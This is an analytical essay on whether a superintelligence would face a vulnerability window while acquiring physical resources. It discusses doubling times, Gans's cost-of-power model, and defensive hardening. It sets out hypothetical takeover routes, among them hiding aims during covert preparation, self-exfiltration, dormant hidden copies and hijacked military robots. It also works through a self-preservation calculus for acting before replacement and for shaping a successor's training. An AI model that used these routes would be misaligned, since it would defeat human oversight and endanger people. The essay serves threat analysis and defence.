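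People who agree with Bostrom would put P higher still. *Nick Bostrom's "Superintelligence"*, a reconstruction of his argument, gives his central thesis as that existential catastrophe is a plausible *default* outcome of an intelligence explosion. A machine with an even chance of success each year would bring the median below one year, however few people were dangerous. Sotos's drawing of the ceiling effect shows a superintelligence bringing nearly 100 per cent risk almost at once. It adds little there only because he drew the human risk as very high already.

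### Independence

Sotos assumes that the machine and the people act separately, so a superintelligence increases N by one. But it might also help people who could not otherwise do any damage. Righetti modelled this effect for far less capable AI. He estimates that if future systems coached people through laboratory work and planning, the number able to engineer a virus would rise from 89,000 to 981,000, and the yearly chance of an epidemic would rise from 0.15 per cent to about 1 per cent.

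A similar elevenfold increase in Sotos's main example would raise N from 3,000 to 33,000 and cut the median from 231 years to 21, even if the machine itself were perfectly obedient and had a P of zero. Nielsen (2025), in *ASI existential risk*, argues that the power a superintelligence would confer and the lower barriers to dangerous technology are a more basic danger than a rogue machine, so people who find a rogue machine implausible are wrong to dismiss the whole risk.

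Sotos recognises that software can enlarge N, and the second half of his paper is mainly about this. He attributes the effect to savants and counts it as human risk, which is reasonable if savants do all the enlarging before any superintelligence exists. If a superintelligence does some of it, he has counted part of the superintelligence's effect as human risk.

It is also unclear how many entries on the list a machine would count as. The 700 OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face shared messages, so they weren't 700 independent actors, but calling them one actor seems wrong too.

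### Constant risk and a single outcome

The formula also requires N and P to stay the same every year, but Sotos expects N to grow quickly. If N started at 3,000 and grew by 10 per cent a year, the median would be about 33 years instead of 231. This strengthens his case for worrying about biotechnology and makes the 28 days look even less like a measurement.

The risk from superintelligence may also not be constant from year to year. EA Forum's *State vs. step risk* explains a distinction that seems to originate with Bostrom. A state risk, such as an asteroid impact, builds up for as long as we remain exposed to it. A step risk comes with a transition and generally doesn't depend on how long the transition takes. The page suggests that AI is perhaps the clearest example of a step risk.

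If the arrival of superintelligence carried a one-time 30 per cent chance of catastrophe and no danger afterwards, it would cut the median lifespan roughly in half. With 3,000 biologists the median would fall from 231 years to 112, and with 180,000 it would fall from 3.9 years to 1.9. A larger number of dangerous people would still mean fewer years to lose, but it would no longer reduce the proportion lost to superintelligence, which would stay the same.

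The formula also allows only two outcomes, either someone ends civilisation or nothing happens, so it can't represent a disaster that leaves people more exposed to the next one. EA Forum's *Compound existential risk* illustrates such combinations with the deadliest accident in aviation history, in which two aircraft collided on a runway. An attack at another airport had diverted traffic there, and the congestion kept aircraft from using separate routes for taxiing and take-off as usual. Power and water failures can combine in the same way, and the formula can't show how much worse off a town is when it has lost both.

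Sotos uses "existential threat" to cover both human extinction and a collapse of civilisation, meaning a profound loss of technological capacity. An irreversible takeover by a machine that kept people alive and civilisation running would be neither. EA Forum's *Total existential risk* says that comparing such risks by their contribution to a total assumes they differ only in probability. That assumption is doubtful here. The review *Extinction of the human species* finds it unclear whether pandemics, nuclear war or environmental damage could plausibly cause extinction, although it considers them well worth preventing. If people can mostly cause collapses from which survivors might rebuild, while a superintelligence could permanently end human control, then the risk from 50,000 biologists is not equivalent to the risk from the machine, even when the probabilities match.

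Resilience plays only a small part in this scheme. Stored food that helps a country through a blackout would lower P if it prevented a collapse. If it only helped survivors rebuild afterwards, it would not change the median.

### What the calculation supports

Sotos is right that the danger from a superintelligence depends on what else is dangerous. Someone deciding where to spend money needs to compare risks, and if the human risk is much larger, reducing it should usually come first. The philosopher Adam Elga makes the general point in a forum discussion of two risks that humanity has to survive. In his example, the larger risk leaves an 80 per cent chance of survival, and mitigating it raises the overall chance of survival by about 24 per cent more than mitigating the smaller one. He agrees that the difference is modest when the chance of surviving each risk is above 90 per cent.

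The comparison has to include probabilities as well as numbers of people. Sotos argues that the peripheral system with the most people able to misuse it will dominate the total, and he thinks this is biotechnology. By that reasoning, protecting power and water would hardly alter the human risk. But he counts only two people able to start a global nuclear catastrophe, and if each had a one-in-a-thousand yearly chance of doing so, together they would add as much risk as 2,000 biologists. He gives no figure for the number of people who could end civilisation by disabling internet-connected systems, so his calculation can't be used to rank those systems.

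His argument works best as a point about timing, which the formula doesn't include. Suppose a superintelligence arrives in 20 years. If 180,000 people each have a one-in-a-million chance per year of ending civilisation, there is a 97 per cent chance that it has ended before then, and it would be strange to work on the machine now. With only 3,000 such people, there is a 94 per cent chance that civilisation still exists when the machine arrives. At that point the machine's own yearly probability matters far more than anything else in the formula, and reducing it depends on what the machine would still need to obtain.

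## Why physical resources take time to obtain

Sotos disagrees with the pessimists, but for the sake of argument he grants that the new superintelligence immediately devises an impregnable plan for foreseeing and resisting human attacks. The vulnerability window then exists only if the plan depends on something the machine still has to wait for. His examples are the transmitters every thousand feet, seven billion doses of vaccine-resistant smallpox, and the DNA sequence of every human being.

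Covering the world's land alone with a square grid of transmitters at that spacing would take about 1.6 billion of them. Somebody would have to make them, install them, including on mountainsides, and connect them to power. Sequencing everyone's DNA would require samples from roughly eight billion people, many of whom live far from a laboratory.

In a footnote, Sotos takes the case for limiting a superintelligence's tools to its logical extreme, where the best defence is a material civilisation that couldn't build a superintelligence. Few people would accept that defence, but the reasoning also applies on a smaller scale, because a machine that has to make its own tools takes longer than one that finds them ready-made.

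### When a delay would help

The window is useful only if the machine's plan requires a scarce item and the machine has no substitute at hand. People must also be able to notice its attempt to get the item and act on what they notice.

Sotos's smallpox example is weak because person-to-person spread could substitute for giving every victim a dose. The DNA example is stronger, since a plan that really depended on everyone's genome couldn't work with only half of them. Everybody would notice a worldwide sequencing programme, but that wouldn't help unless somebody recognised it as part of an attack, and many might welcome it as a free health check.

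Timothy Lee, who writes the newsletter Understanding AI, thinks people would notice an AI preparing for war. He was replying to a reader who cited an essay by Holden Karnofsky, a writer on AI risk, in which AIs develop enough military equipment to overpower civilisation. Lee imagines an AI with a trillion dollars and the virtual labour of a million workers. It would need a permit to build a large factory almost anywhere in the developed world, and local officials would want to meet the chief executive. Some of the skilled workers it recruited would realise what they were building and tell the government. If it chose a deserted island instead, it would first have to build a port and an airport, and the United States would probably notice the deliveries. Lee accepts that small workshops around the world might secretly produce a lot of small arms, but he thinks a global war requires bigger equipment.

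The war in Ukraine casts some doubt on that last point. Denain and Rivière (2026), of the research group Epoch AI, note in *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* that production of small attack drones grew to more than two million a year from artisan workshops, without traditional factories at the start. Important weapons therefore don't always come from large, conspicuous plants. But those workshops weren't hiding from their own government, so their success doesn't show that a machine could do the same in secret.

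Even if people recognise an attack, they may not be able to stop it. In *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) treat each step towards a catastrophe as a claim that needs its own evidence. They add that blocking an essential step reduces the risk from that pathway but may leave others open. A defender who finds the scarce item in one plan has therefore learned little about how to stop a machine that can choose among many plans, including some that need no scarce item.

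### Detection, response and acquisition

If we count days from the machine's first hostile step, the defence succeeds when:

detection time + response time < acquisition time

Detection time is how long people take to recognise what is happening. Response time is how long they then need to stop it. Acquisition time is how long the machine takes to obtain the physical resources its plan requires.

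Hardening can change the time needed for detection, response or acquisition. An alarm that sounds when a building draws an unusual amount of power speeds up detection. A manual switch that the night staff have practised using speeds up response. A supplier who checks customers' identities before shipping dangerous equipment slows acquisition. Ten days gained on any of the three are worth the same, so a defender can choose whichever measures gain time at the lowest cost.

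Sienicki and Sienicki describe a "capability-control gap", meaning the capabilities of AI minus society's capacity to control it. They admit that neither quantity has an agreed unit, and that a widening gap doesn't by itself show that control has become inadequate. Comparing times in days avoids the problem of units, but nobody has measured these times for a superintelligence, which might also change them.

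A superintelligence might acquire resources before doing anything openly hostile. Bostrom's AI, which hides its intentions until it is strong, could spend years buying lorries, chips and laboratory equipment for an apparently honest business. It would then already have what it needed by the time it took a step that anyone could recognise as hostile. Alarms for hostile behaviour can't prevent this. A defence would have to limit what even well-behaved systems can accumulate, and their owners would object.

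### Why the doubling time matters so much

Acquisition is hardest to slow when the thing acquired helps to make more of itself, as robots that build robots would. The stock then doubles at intervals, and the time needed is:

acquisition time = doubling time × log₂(stock needed ÷ starting stock)

Suppose a machine has 1,000 units of something and needs 1,000,000, which takes about ten doublings. If each doubling takes 30 days, the machine will need about 300 days. If each takes 7 days, it will need about 70. A defence that takes 150 days to detect and stop the machine would succeed with about 150 days to spare in the first case, but would be about 80 days too late in the second. The defence succeeds only if each doubling takes more than about 15 days.

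If the defenders had cut the starting stock tenfold, to 100 units, the machine would need only 3.3 more doublings, which would take 100 days in the slow case and 23 in the fast one. In the fast case it would still finish in 93 days and win. To hold out for 150 days by this method alone, the defenders would have to leave it with almost nothing, about a third of one unit.

So denying resources to something that grows exponentially delays it by a fixed amount of time. Removing 900 of the 1,000 units delays it by 3.3 doublings, and removing 90 of the remaining 100 delays it by another 3.3. The last few units matter as much as the first several hundred and are likely to be the hardest to find.

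Even this fixed delay may not help the defenders. If an alarm goes off only when the stock reaches 100,000 units, a smaller starting stock postpones the alarm by as much as it postpones the attack, so the defenders still have 3.3 doublings in which to respond. Lowering the alarm's threshold to 10,000 units would double that time.

Slowing the growth itself is more effective. A safeguard that stretched each doubling from 7 days to 16 would lengthen the whole process to 160 days, and the defence would win. It would be better still if the machine needed a part it couldn't make for itself. If outside suppliers can provide enough of that part for only 1,000 new units a day, growth stops being exponential and reaching a million units takes almost three years.

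### How fast real industry grows

Robot production today doubles much more slowly than every 30 days. Denain and Rivière estimate that manufacturers made about 16,000 humanoid robots in 2025, with production doubling every six months. They don't trust that trend, because it starts from a tiny number and most buyers want the robots for research or marketing. Four-legged robots are a better guide, with about 81,000 made and production doubling every ten months. Production of robotic arms, a much older business, doubles about every eight years.

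Denain and Rivière also looked at sudden jumps in demand. American production of fighter aircraft grew 1.25-fold a year before the Second World War and 2.8-fold a year during it. The United States took four years to build up synthetic rubber production from almost nothing, even with massive government funding. From the most comparable cases, they infer that a similar jump in demand would cut the doubling time for four-legged robots to between five and eight months, and for mature products such as drones to between 10 and 16 months.

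Most of the delay comes from building factories and obtaining parts. Tesla's Shanghai plant went from groundbreaking to trial production in eight months. Denain and Rivière think six to nine months is realistic in China if money is not a constraint, compared with two years or more in most Western countries, although converting an existing car plant can take as little as six months. The scarcest parts are precision reducers, the gears that let a small motor move a heavy limb. If all suitable reducers made today went into humanoid robots, manufacturers could build only about 500,000 robots a year. If demand surged, reducer supply might plausibly grow ten- to thirtyfold by 2030.

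These figures assume that people run the factories. In *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (2026), Damon Binder, a researcher at the grant-maker Coefficient Giving, calculates how fast the American economy could expand by reinvesting its output if robots did all the work. Such an economy could produce every input it needs, including its workers. Binder uses official tables of what each of 402 industries buys from the others, along with data on the machinery and buildings each one holds. He finds that production would double roughly every year, or in well under two years after allowing for construction delays.

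His longer series, *The AI Industrial Explosion*, gives growth rates of 0.63 to 0.68 a year, or a doubling time of just over a year, when it accounts for the time needed to complete buildings and equipment. It also explains why such delays matter more as growth speeds up. A six-month wait for a building has little effect if the economy doubles in a year, but weekly doubling would be impossible if every round of growth needed a new building that took that long.

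Binder's estimate assumes the production methods of 2017 and no new technology, so it isn't a forecast of what a superintelligence could do. He thinks the true rate would probably be higher. But today's economy starts with few robots, so he expects its total output to take several years to double for the first time. Electricity generation would double in about four years and again in another two. He doesn't expect minerals to stop growth, since mining is only about 1 per cent of output. Cheap oil would run out, and an economy that gave up fossil fuels would take closer to two years to double.

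Others consider much faster growth possible. Davidson and Hadshar's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025) is the best-known version of this idea. Davidson discussed it further with the philosopher Will MacAskill in *When will AI transform the physical world?*, a conversation published by the research group Forethought. They describe three phases, in which AI first directs human workers, machines then copy themselves without human help, and factories finally build things with atomic precision. They also discuss the case for output doubling every week and the limits that natural resources might impose.

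A reader of *The Industrial Explosion* points out that fruit flies can double their total mass every one to three days without a worldwide supply chain. This shows that physics allows very fast growth, but not how long people or machines would need to engineer something similar that could run a mine.

The last column of the table assumes ten doublings at a constant rate, which is the thousandfold increase in the example above.

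| Case | Doubling time | Thousandfold growth |
|---|---|---|
| Robotic arms, recent trend (Denain and Rivière) | 98 months | 81 years |
| Four-legged robots, recent trend (Denain and Rivière) | 10 months | 8 years |
| Four-legged robots after a jump in demand (Denain and Rivière) | 5–8 months | 4–7 years |
| Fully automated economy (Binder) | About 1 year | 10 years |
| Weekly doubling (Forethought) | 7 days | 70 days |
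| Fruit flies (a reader of *The Industrial Explosion*) | 1–3 days | 10–30 days |

A defence that takes 150 days would be ready years early in the first four cases and too late in the last two. The first four are based on production data, while nobody has yet built an industry like the last two. But the data cover whole industries, and a hostile machine might not need to multiply anything a thousandfold. If it could steal a tenth of what it needed, it would need only 3.3 doublings to reach the full amount.

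### The people who keep the machines running

Lee also argues that an AI would depend on human maintenance, because people repair the equipment that supplies its computers with electricity and data connections. In the article that began the discussion, he wrote that few if any robots had the agility and dexterity to fix overhead power lines or underground cables, drive delivery lorries or replace failing servers. An AI that wiped out humanity before such robots existed would soon lose its own power supply.

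Most humanoid robots on sale can't do much useful work, according to Denain and Rivière. Even if they suddenly could, and massive demand began at the end of 2027, Denain and Rivière would expect production of perhaps five to ten million a year by the end of 2030. Binder thinks robots lack the right control. People have used remote manipulators to handle radioactive material since the late 1940s, and he reasons that an AI able to do any remote job could also operate such machines.

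Lee's argument is stronger against early extermination than against takeover. A machine could keep people alive and pay them to keep mending cables. One of Lee's readers notes that he can earn money from a remote job and hire people in cities he will never visit, and that an AI could do the same. The machine might also need much less than the whole human economy. A few robots, some spare chips and some solar panels might keep a small installation running for years while the machine built more. If its badly specified goal didn't require it to survive, a possible power cut might not deter it.

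Some of Lee's readers took his argument as a proposal for hardening. One suggested banning robots dexterous enough to maintain computers and other robots, so that maintaining them would still require people. Another thought it would be enough to require an on-site operator, who might supervise ten robots and would be the only one able to control them. The first reader objected that inspectors could easily miss a hidden wireless connection, whereas they could see whether a robot had human-level dexterity.

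Either rule would make physical resources take longer to obtain for as long as it was in force. Binder doubts that restrictions on automation would last, because a country that allowed the robots would become vastly richer within a few years and "someone would say yes." A ban would also greatly reduce production, so it would not be worth the cost if no superintelligence ever came.

### Gans's model of the cost of power

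A machine that starts with nothing is held back by delay and also by the resources it must use up to gain power. In *Self-Regulating Artificial General Intelligence*, the economist Gans (2018) modelled how much power an AI would choose to acquire if power itself used up resources. He used Bostrom's example of an AI whose only goal is to make paperclips and which might turn the whole Earth into paperclip factories.

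In his model, everyone has a strength between 0 and 1, and the strong can take everything that weaker people hold. People of strength s hold resources f(s). The AI begins with no strength and no resources. Reaching strength y costs it c(y), and that cost rises at least as steeply as the AI gets stronger. The AI therefore chooses the y that makes this as large as possible:

total resources of everyone weaker than y − c(y)

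The AI keeps getting stronger as long as the next person's resources, f(y), are worth more than the extra cost of overpowering that person, c′(y), which is the slope of the cost curve. If this is true for everyone up to the strongest person, the AI takes everything.

Suppose, for example, that everyone holds the same amount of resources, that the total is 1, and that c(y) is k × y² ÷ 2. The extra cost at strength y is then k × y. If k is 0.8, even the strongest person is worth overpowering and the AI takes everything. If hardening raises k to 2, the AI stops at y = 0.5 and leaves the stronger half of humanity alone.

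Gans also requires the AI to use only resources it has already taken for each step. Since it starts with nothing, it can't begin unless it can take something from at least the weakest person without using any resources. Gans notes that philosophers usually imagine the AI persuading people or trading services with them at this stage. The easiest targets therefore matter far more than the amount they own would suggest, because the AI uses what it takes from them to attack everyone else.

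The model doesn't include time, so it can't show whether people could react soon enough. It also rules out coalitions, although people under attack would presumably band together. Gans doesn't estimate how much a superintelligence could reduce c. Bostrom's view that power resides in the brain implies that a superintelligence could reduce c to almost nothing.

Gans ends with a more reassuring result, which assumes that an AI can gain power only by switching on a second AI that specialises in gaining power. The specialist would keep all the resources for itself, which is the same problem we face with the paperclip-maker. A superintelligent paperclip-maker would foresee this and leave the specialist switched off. The result doesn't hold if the first AI can gain power by itself or build a specialist that shares its goal. A person could also switch on a power-seeking AI directly.

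### How much of the delay intelligence can remove

*Critique of Superintelligence Part 2*, a 2018 essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that a superintelligence would have to wait for physical experiments, because computers can't simulate most real systems well enough to make experiments unnecessary. It would also need energy supplies, raw materials, factories, trained staff and permits, which the essay expects would take years or even decades to put in place. Better technology would shorten this work only after the superintelligence had built the factories to make that technology.

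A commenter on the essay replied that self-copying machines could start from a tiny sample and double every 100 seconds, producing a million intercontinental missiles in about two hours, or more realistically within days. The commenter suggested extracting uranium for the warheads from the sea, which another reader calculated would take more water than the Mediterranean holds. That estimate is about ten times too high, but even half the Mediterranean would be difficult to process unnoticed. Rapid growth shortens the time needed to obtain resources, but it can also make the activity much easier to detect.

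A superintelligence should greatly shorten some delays. It could produce designs in minutes, find idle factories and plan deliveries better than any human manager. Delays from physical work should shrink less. In a discussion at Understanding AI, one participant gives the example of a million AIs designing a rocket while thinking a hundred times faster than humans. They might finish the design very quickly, but they would still have to test it in the physical world.

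How long a project takes a superintelligence depends on which stages it can speed up. Suppose a project takes 300 days, with 60 for design and 240 for construction. If a superintelligence did the design instantly, the project would still take 240 days, and a defence that takes 150 days to prepare would be ready first. If it also halved the construction time, the project would take 120 days and finish before the defence was ready. Tesla built its Shanghai factory in eight months, while similar projects in most Western countries take two years or more, which suggests that good organisation alone can more than halve construction time.

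A superintelligence might also learn more from each thing it builds. If growth speeds up as manufacturers gain experience, a superintelligence that learns ten times as much from each robot would reach any given doubling time with a tenth as many robots. That is a large advantage, equivalent to a head start of 3.3 doublings, but it would still have to build the robots.

The date a superintelligence arrives may matter more than the factors above. If a hostile plan needed ten million capable robots, a superintelligence starting with the 16,000 humanoids made in 2025 would have to double their number more than nine times, even if those robots could do the work. But Binder expects ordinary investors to build tens of millions of robots within a few years of AI becoming able to do human work, because the robots would be profitable. A superintelligence that arrived after that might find most of what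 it needed already built and connected to a network. How quickly it could acquire the robots would then depend on how well their owners had protected them.

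## How a superintelligence might avoid the delay

A machine could avoid waiting by taking over robots that people have built. People who expect a superintelligence to win have proposed several other ways. Each contradicts an assumption that Sotos's argument depends on: that the machine lacks an item its plan requires, that it has no substitute, that people notice it trying to get the item, or that they can still stop it once they notice.

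### Things that copy themselves

If a plan needs seven billion copies of something that replicates itself, nobody has to manufacture them all. One copy becomes seven billion in just under 33 doublings. For anything contagious, including the smallpox in Sotos's example, the scarce item is a single working specimen.

In *What's an example of how ASI takeover could occur?*, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that warns against building artificial superintelligence (ASI), describes microorganisms or tiny machines that replicate so quickly that a single specimen could grow into a large industry or a decisive weapon. Working at a small scale would also make a superintelligence's activity faster and often harder to detect. MIRI cites algae as evidence that such fast replication is physically possible, since they are in effect solar-powered factories that can double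 in number in less than a day. At one doubling a day, 33 doublings take about a month.

Something that copies itself doesn't have to be manufactured in large numbers, but somebody still has to make the first specimen and find out whether it works. MIRI acknowledges that a superintelligence might need human help to progress from weak machinery to stronger machinery. So there is still a delay, but it comes before release, when far fewer people could notice the work. Developing one organism might be visible only to a supplier and a few laboratory staff, whereas everybody would see a programme to install a billion transmitters.

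Hardening therefore has to begin with those suppliers and laboratories. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) sets out a framework for what governments should do once an AI system is operating outside anyone's control. It recommends regulation to monitor bioengineering production equipment, which would also make things harder for terrorists.

Hardening can also work after release. If each case of a disease leads to two more, preventing slightly more than half of all infections makes the outbreak shrink. If each case leads to six more, defenders have to prevent more than five in six. Growth stops once each case leads to fewer than one new case on average, whereas confiscating most of a stock of robots only postpones growth. Malicious software that spreads between control computers has a similar threshold, and neighbouring waterworks that use different equipment help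 to keep its spread below it. However, a clever designer would aim for something that spreads very easily, so no defender can be sure of staying below the threshold.

A superintelligence can also copy itself. Gruetzemacher imagines an AI system that, before the authorities contain it, hides dormant copies of itself on consumer devices, along with a program that monitors the news and restarts the system when the emergency measures end. In that case, people would have noticed the attack and responded in time without fully stopping it.

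### Means that already exist

Sotos concedes that a superintelligence will have several ways to end civilisation "at its disposal" as soon as it forms. This is hard to reconcile with his vulnerability window, because a machine that can use what already exists has no reason to wait for its transmitters. To show how exploitable connected systems are, he cites the 48 billion automated phone calls Americans receive each year, which nobody has managed to prevent.

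A superintelligence might also need to capture only a fraction of a country's military forces. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* is about small groups of people who use AI to seize power, but its reasoning also applies to a machine acting alone. It suggests that an attacker with strong hacking abilities could take control of autonomous systems and robots that a state's military has already deployed. A fraction of them might be enough, since coups have succeeded with a few battalions when those battalions could keep everyone else from intervening. Securing 90% of a country's military robots may therefore provide much less than 90% of the protection that securing all of them would.

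Sotos's two positions are compatible if people have to create the window. On that reading, the existence of dangerous systems is the reason to harden them, and the objection applies to a world that hasn't done so. Sotos takes the American controls on nuclear weapons as a model, calling them inevitably flawed but successful so far. Those controls have succeeded against human beings, the only opponents against whom anyone has been able to test them.

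The delay also depends on whether the machine is trying to break a system or use it. An attacker who gains control of a power grid might cause a blackout within minutes. But a machine that tries to keep the grid running for its own use while people try to take it back needs repair crews and spare parts, which are subject to the delays Lee described.

Gruetzemacher proposes a rule that autonomous robots must stop working unless they periodically receive a cryptographic authorisation from infrastructure under human control. This is a coded permission that outsiders can't practically forge. The check would be built into the hardware so that new software couldn't override it. If each permission lasted one day, whoever seized a fleet of robots could use it for a day at most. To keep using the robots, a superintelligence would have to get new permissions from the people who issue them.

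### People the machine can hire or deceive

Bostrom's plague scenario already includes human accomplices, but in MIRI's version the people who help don't need to have bad intentions. A superintelligence could hire a stranger online without revealing what the work is for or that the customer is an AI. It could then get physical work done without a body of its own, and people would be less likely to notice because its orders would look like everyone else's.

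Holden Karnofsky suggests further methods in *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, an essay on his blog Cold Takes. AIs might blackmail people, or sincerely promise better treatment later to those who help now. The helpers could rent servers and buy land for what he calls an "AI headquarters", a place where AIs can safely run computers and factories. Because a human would officially own the property, the authorities could find the danger very hard to detect.

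Still, relying on people is risky for a superintelligence. Gruetzemacher builds on a security framework that Vermeer and Heitzenrater developed at RAND, an American research organisation. They want defenders to close the routes that are certain to work, so that a superintelligence has to use methods such as persuasion, which have a significant chance of failing or being detected.

The chance of detection grows with the number of recruits. Suppose each recruit has a 2 per cent chance of becoming suspicious and telling someone who acts on it. The chance that the plan is exposed is then 2 per cent with one recruit, 33 per cent with 20 and 87 per cent with 100.

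The 2 per cent chance that each recruit exposes the plan is an invented figure, though, and a superintelligence would try to reduce it. Researchers have begun to measure how persuasive present AI systems are, and a superintelligence should be more persuasive. It could also divide the work so finely that no recruit knew anything worth reporting. If the chance fell to 0.1 per cent for each recruit, 100 recruits would expose the plan less than one time in ten.

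Defenders can limit what any one person can give away. Gruetzemacher would require two people to be physically present to restart a large power system after an emergency shutdown. If the machine could win over one employee in ten, and the two decided independently, it would win over both only one time in a hundred. But their decisions might not be independent, because a forged message that deceives the first engineer may well deceive the second, particularly if both rely on the same screen. The rule works better when the two have different sources of information and different superiors.

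Limiting how much of a dangerous material anyone can buy without an inspection also helps because the supplier doesn't have to work out whether the customer is honest, criminal or an honest person working for a machine.

### A machine that hides its aims

*Superintelligence 8* describes Bostrom's four-phase takeover scenario. In the first phase, researchers build a "seed" AI, which becomes more and more helpful at improving itself. In the second, the AI becomes the main force behind its own improvement, and an intelligence explosion follows. In the third, *covert preparation*, it works out a robust long-term plan while appearing friendly, and escapes human control if it needs to. In the fourth, *overt implementation*, it is strong enough to stop hiding and carries out the plan, perhaps killing people at the outset to remove opposition.

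The third phase of the argument is that people will not notice in time. Even a delay of years does not help them if every purchase looks innocent. MIRI expects a superintelligence to give nobody cause for concern until it is confident of winning. Anything visible it did before then would probably be meant to distract or confuse people.

In *A rogue superintelligence could wait decades before striking*, the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy argues that a machine that doesn't age could spend decades becoming part of telecommunications, energy grids, finance and supply chains. People would come to depend on it, and it could gradually steer their policies. By the time it acted openly, they would have lost most of their ability to resist.

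The weakness in this is that waiting has a price. Gruetzemacher considers a world in which resilience measures have removed the easiest routes to power. In such a world, he writes, systems that know they will soon be replaced "may take significant risks". The replacement might be a model with better aims, which would not carry on the plan. He makes the remark in passing and offers no evidence for it, but the underlying logic is easy to set out. A machine does better to act now when:

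chance of success now > chance of surviving the wait × chance of success later

Suppose a machine would have a 20 per cent chance of success if it acted today and would be certain to succeed if it waited three years. If its owners have a 50 per cent chance of replacing it each year, it has only a 12.5 per cent chance of lasting that long, so it is more likely to succeed by acting today. If the yearly chance of replacement is 20 per cent, it has a 51 per cent chance of lasting, so it is more likely to succeed by waiting. AI companies have lately replaced their leading models within months, which would make it hard for a model to carry out a plan that takes decades.

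A machine might escape this pressure by influencing the training of its successor so that the successor shared its goal, or by keeping a copy running somewhere its owners didn't know about. It would then lose little by being replaced. An impatient machine strikes earlier and with a worse plan, but people benefit only if their defences are good enough to defeat that plan. If hardening reduces the machine's chance of success by the same proportion at every date, it makes the machine more likely to lose whenever it acts but doesn't change how acting early compares with waiting.

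Gruetzemacher also describes a "self-exfiltration window", a brief period in which a capable system has become independent of its owners but still relies on computers and networks that people can identify. This resembles Sotos's window, but it begins when the machine escapes, which may happen long before it does anything openly hostile. Investigators who treated any escape as an emergency would have that extra time to respond, but they would also face many false alarms and would still miss a machine that prepared quietly while working for its owners.

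People can notice an AI accumulating resources without knowing its purpose. In the discussion below *Superintelligence 8*, one participant worries about a share-trading AI that gathers trillions of dollars. Another replies that the world would permanently shut the stock markets before it tolerated such dominance, and would make people sign for their shares in person. That may be too confident, but people in this example could object to one trader owning so much without knowing what the AI was planning.

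Sienicki and Sienicki point out that other safeguards can prevent hazardous actions without anyone having to detect a particular danger first. A water pump that physically can't exceed a safe pressure stays within that limit even if its operator is deceptive. Limits like this are worth much more than better alarms against a machine that conceals its aims. Bostrom's conclusion leaves some room for them. He expects a superintelligence to reshape the Earth's resources to suit its goals "in the absence of effective safety measures arranged by humans in advance". He was probably thinking of measures applied to the machine, but his wording doesn't exclude measures applied to everything around it.

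### Factories and grids that people hand over

A superintelligence that waited might never have to steal the infrastructure it needs. MIRI thinks that people, for economic reasons, will increasingly put infrastructure under the control of AI, or of systems that an AI could hack. It therefore expects any period in which a superintelligence needs humans to keep things running to be "brief". On this view, the superintelligence would not lack what it needs, because people would already have built that infrastructure and switched it on.

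Carlsmith (2021) discusses the incentive to hand over control in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*. He considers systems that outperform the best people at tasks that bring real power, such as engineering or strategy, that make and carry out plans, and that understand how gaining power would affect those plans. He argues that there will be strong incentives to build and use such systems, and that it will be much harder to build ones that never seek power in unintended ways than ones that do but are "at least superficially attractive to deploy". The owner of an automated factory, for example, would see that it was making money but not that the system running it was seeking power.

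Carlsmith also explains that this differs from ordinary equipment failure because a planning system with the goal of keeping control would work against the people trying to regain it. The damage from a plane crash or a nuclear meltdown is passive. Radioactive contamination, for example, is hard to remove, but it isn't trying to spread. Engineers who know how to recover a power grid from a faulty controller may therefore not know how to recover it from a hostile one, which might conceal the fault or undo their repairs.

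In Carlsmith's chain of premises, some deployed systems first seek power and together do more than a trillion dollars of damage. The power-seeking then grows until nearly all of humanity is permanently disempowered. He separates the two steps because people might correct the problem between them, and automated infrastructure would make correction harder. In 2021 he put the chance of the whole sequence happening by 2070 at about 5 per cent, and in May 2022 he raised it to more than 10 per cent. He calls the estimate highly unstable.

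Karnofsky describes a similar danger that doesn't depend on superintelligence. He imagines a company training the first AI that can do anything a person can do from a computer. Training takes far more computing power than running the finished system, so the same computers could then run several hundred million copies for about a year each. That would equal 5 to 10 per cent of the world's working-age population, or more than 100 times the active and reserve personnel of the American armed forces. The copies could earn money and rent more computers, and might soon number in the billions.

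He compares this to a fast-growing population of highly skilled people on another planet, similar in size to the Earth's, who are trying to bring down civilisation using only the internet. They wouldn't need a new kind of weapon, because they could do what human armies and companies do, with more workers. He expects the AIs to behave well for most of the time, as people do before a revolution, while their owners give them more work and connect them to more cars, robots and weapons.

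Turning off the computers is the obvious response, and Karnofsky agrees that it would make life harder for the AIs. But a partial shutdown might not be enough. If people switched off 99 per cent of the computers, the AIs still running would outnumber the American armed forces. Without machines to control, though, a million programs could not do what a million soldiers can. This is why his scenario includes a secure headquarters, which the AIs have to find, buy and equip. Until they have one, people can attack the places where most of the servers are. The AIs therefore still face a delay, though a shorter one than in Sotos's examples.

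Karnofsky also assumes that AIs with hostile aims, including many of those that people use for protection, will co-operate with one another. If that is wrong, loyal systems could help to find disloyal ones. He doesn't claim to have shown that the assumption is true, and he leaves the question of why AIs would attack at all to later essays.

People can hand work over to an AI and keep the ability to take it back. A factory owner, for example, can let an AI run the production line but keep a switch that the AI can't disable. The difficulty is whether anyone would use the switch. Sienicki and Sienicki note that an organisation can keep its legal authority and physical access, yet be unable to intervene in practice because it has no workable alternative. If a hospital's staff no longer know how to schedule operations without its software, the hospital can't safely turn that software off.

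One proposal is to keep independent backup systems, staff who retain the old skills, and procedures that people have tested. These ordinary resilience measures shorten response time because managers spend less time wondering whether the response will do more harm than the problem. They cost money even in years when nothing goes wrong, so competing firms will be tempted to drop them. Buying robots and control systems from several suppliers would add some protection, unless the same AI ended up running all of them.

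### Means that nobody has guarded against

All of these defences depend on people knowing what to defend. A superintelligence might invent something for which they had prepared no lock, limit or alarm. MIRI thinks it would favour strategies that people hadn't foreseen because those are harder to defend against. Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* includes technologies "we haven’t yet concretely anticipated" among the dangers of very rapid progress, alongside drone swarms and engineered weapons.

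Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, both of MIRI, expect humanity to lose such a contest. *We'd Lose*, the online supplement to the sixth chapter of their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, covers what technologies an advanced AI might realistically develop. It describes trying to counter, contain or keep up with superintelligent AIs as a "dicey affair". The printed chapter addresses the objection that even a superintelligence can't break the laws of physics. It also discusses whether a superintelligence would need a long time to develop a decisive technological advantage, which is close to the question Sotos raises.

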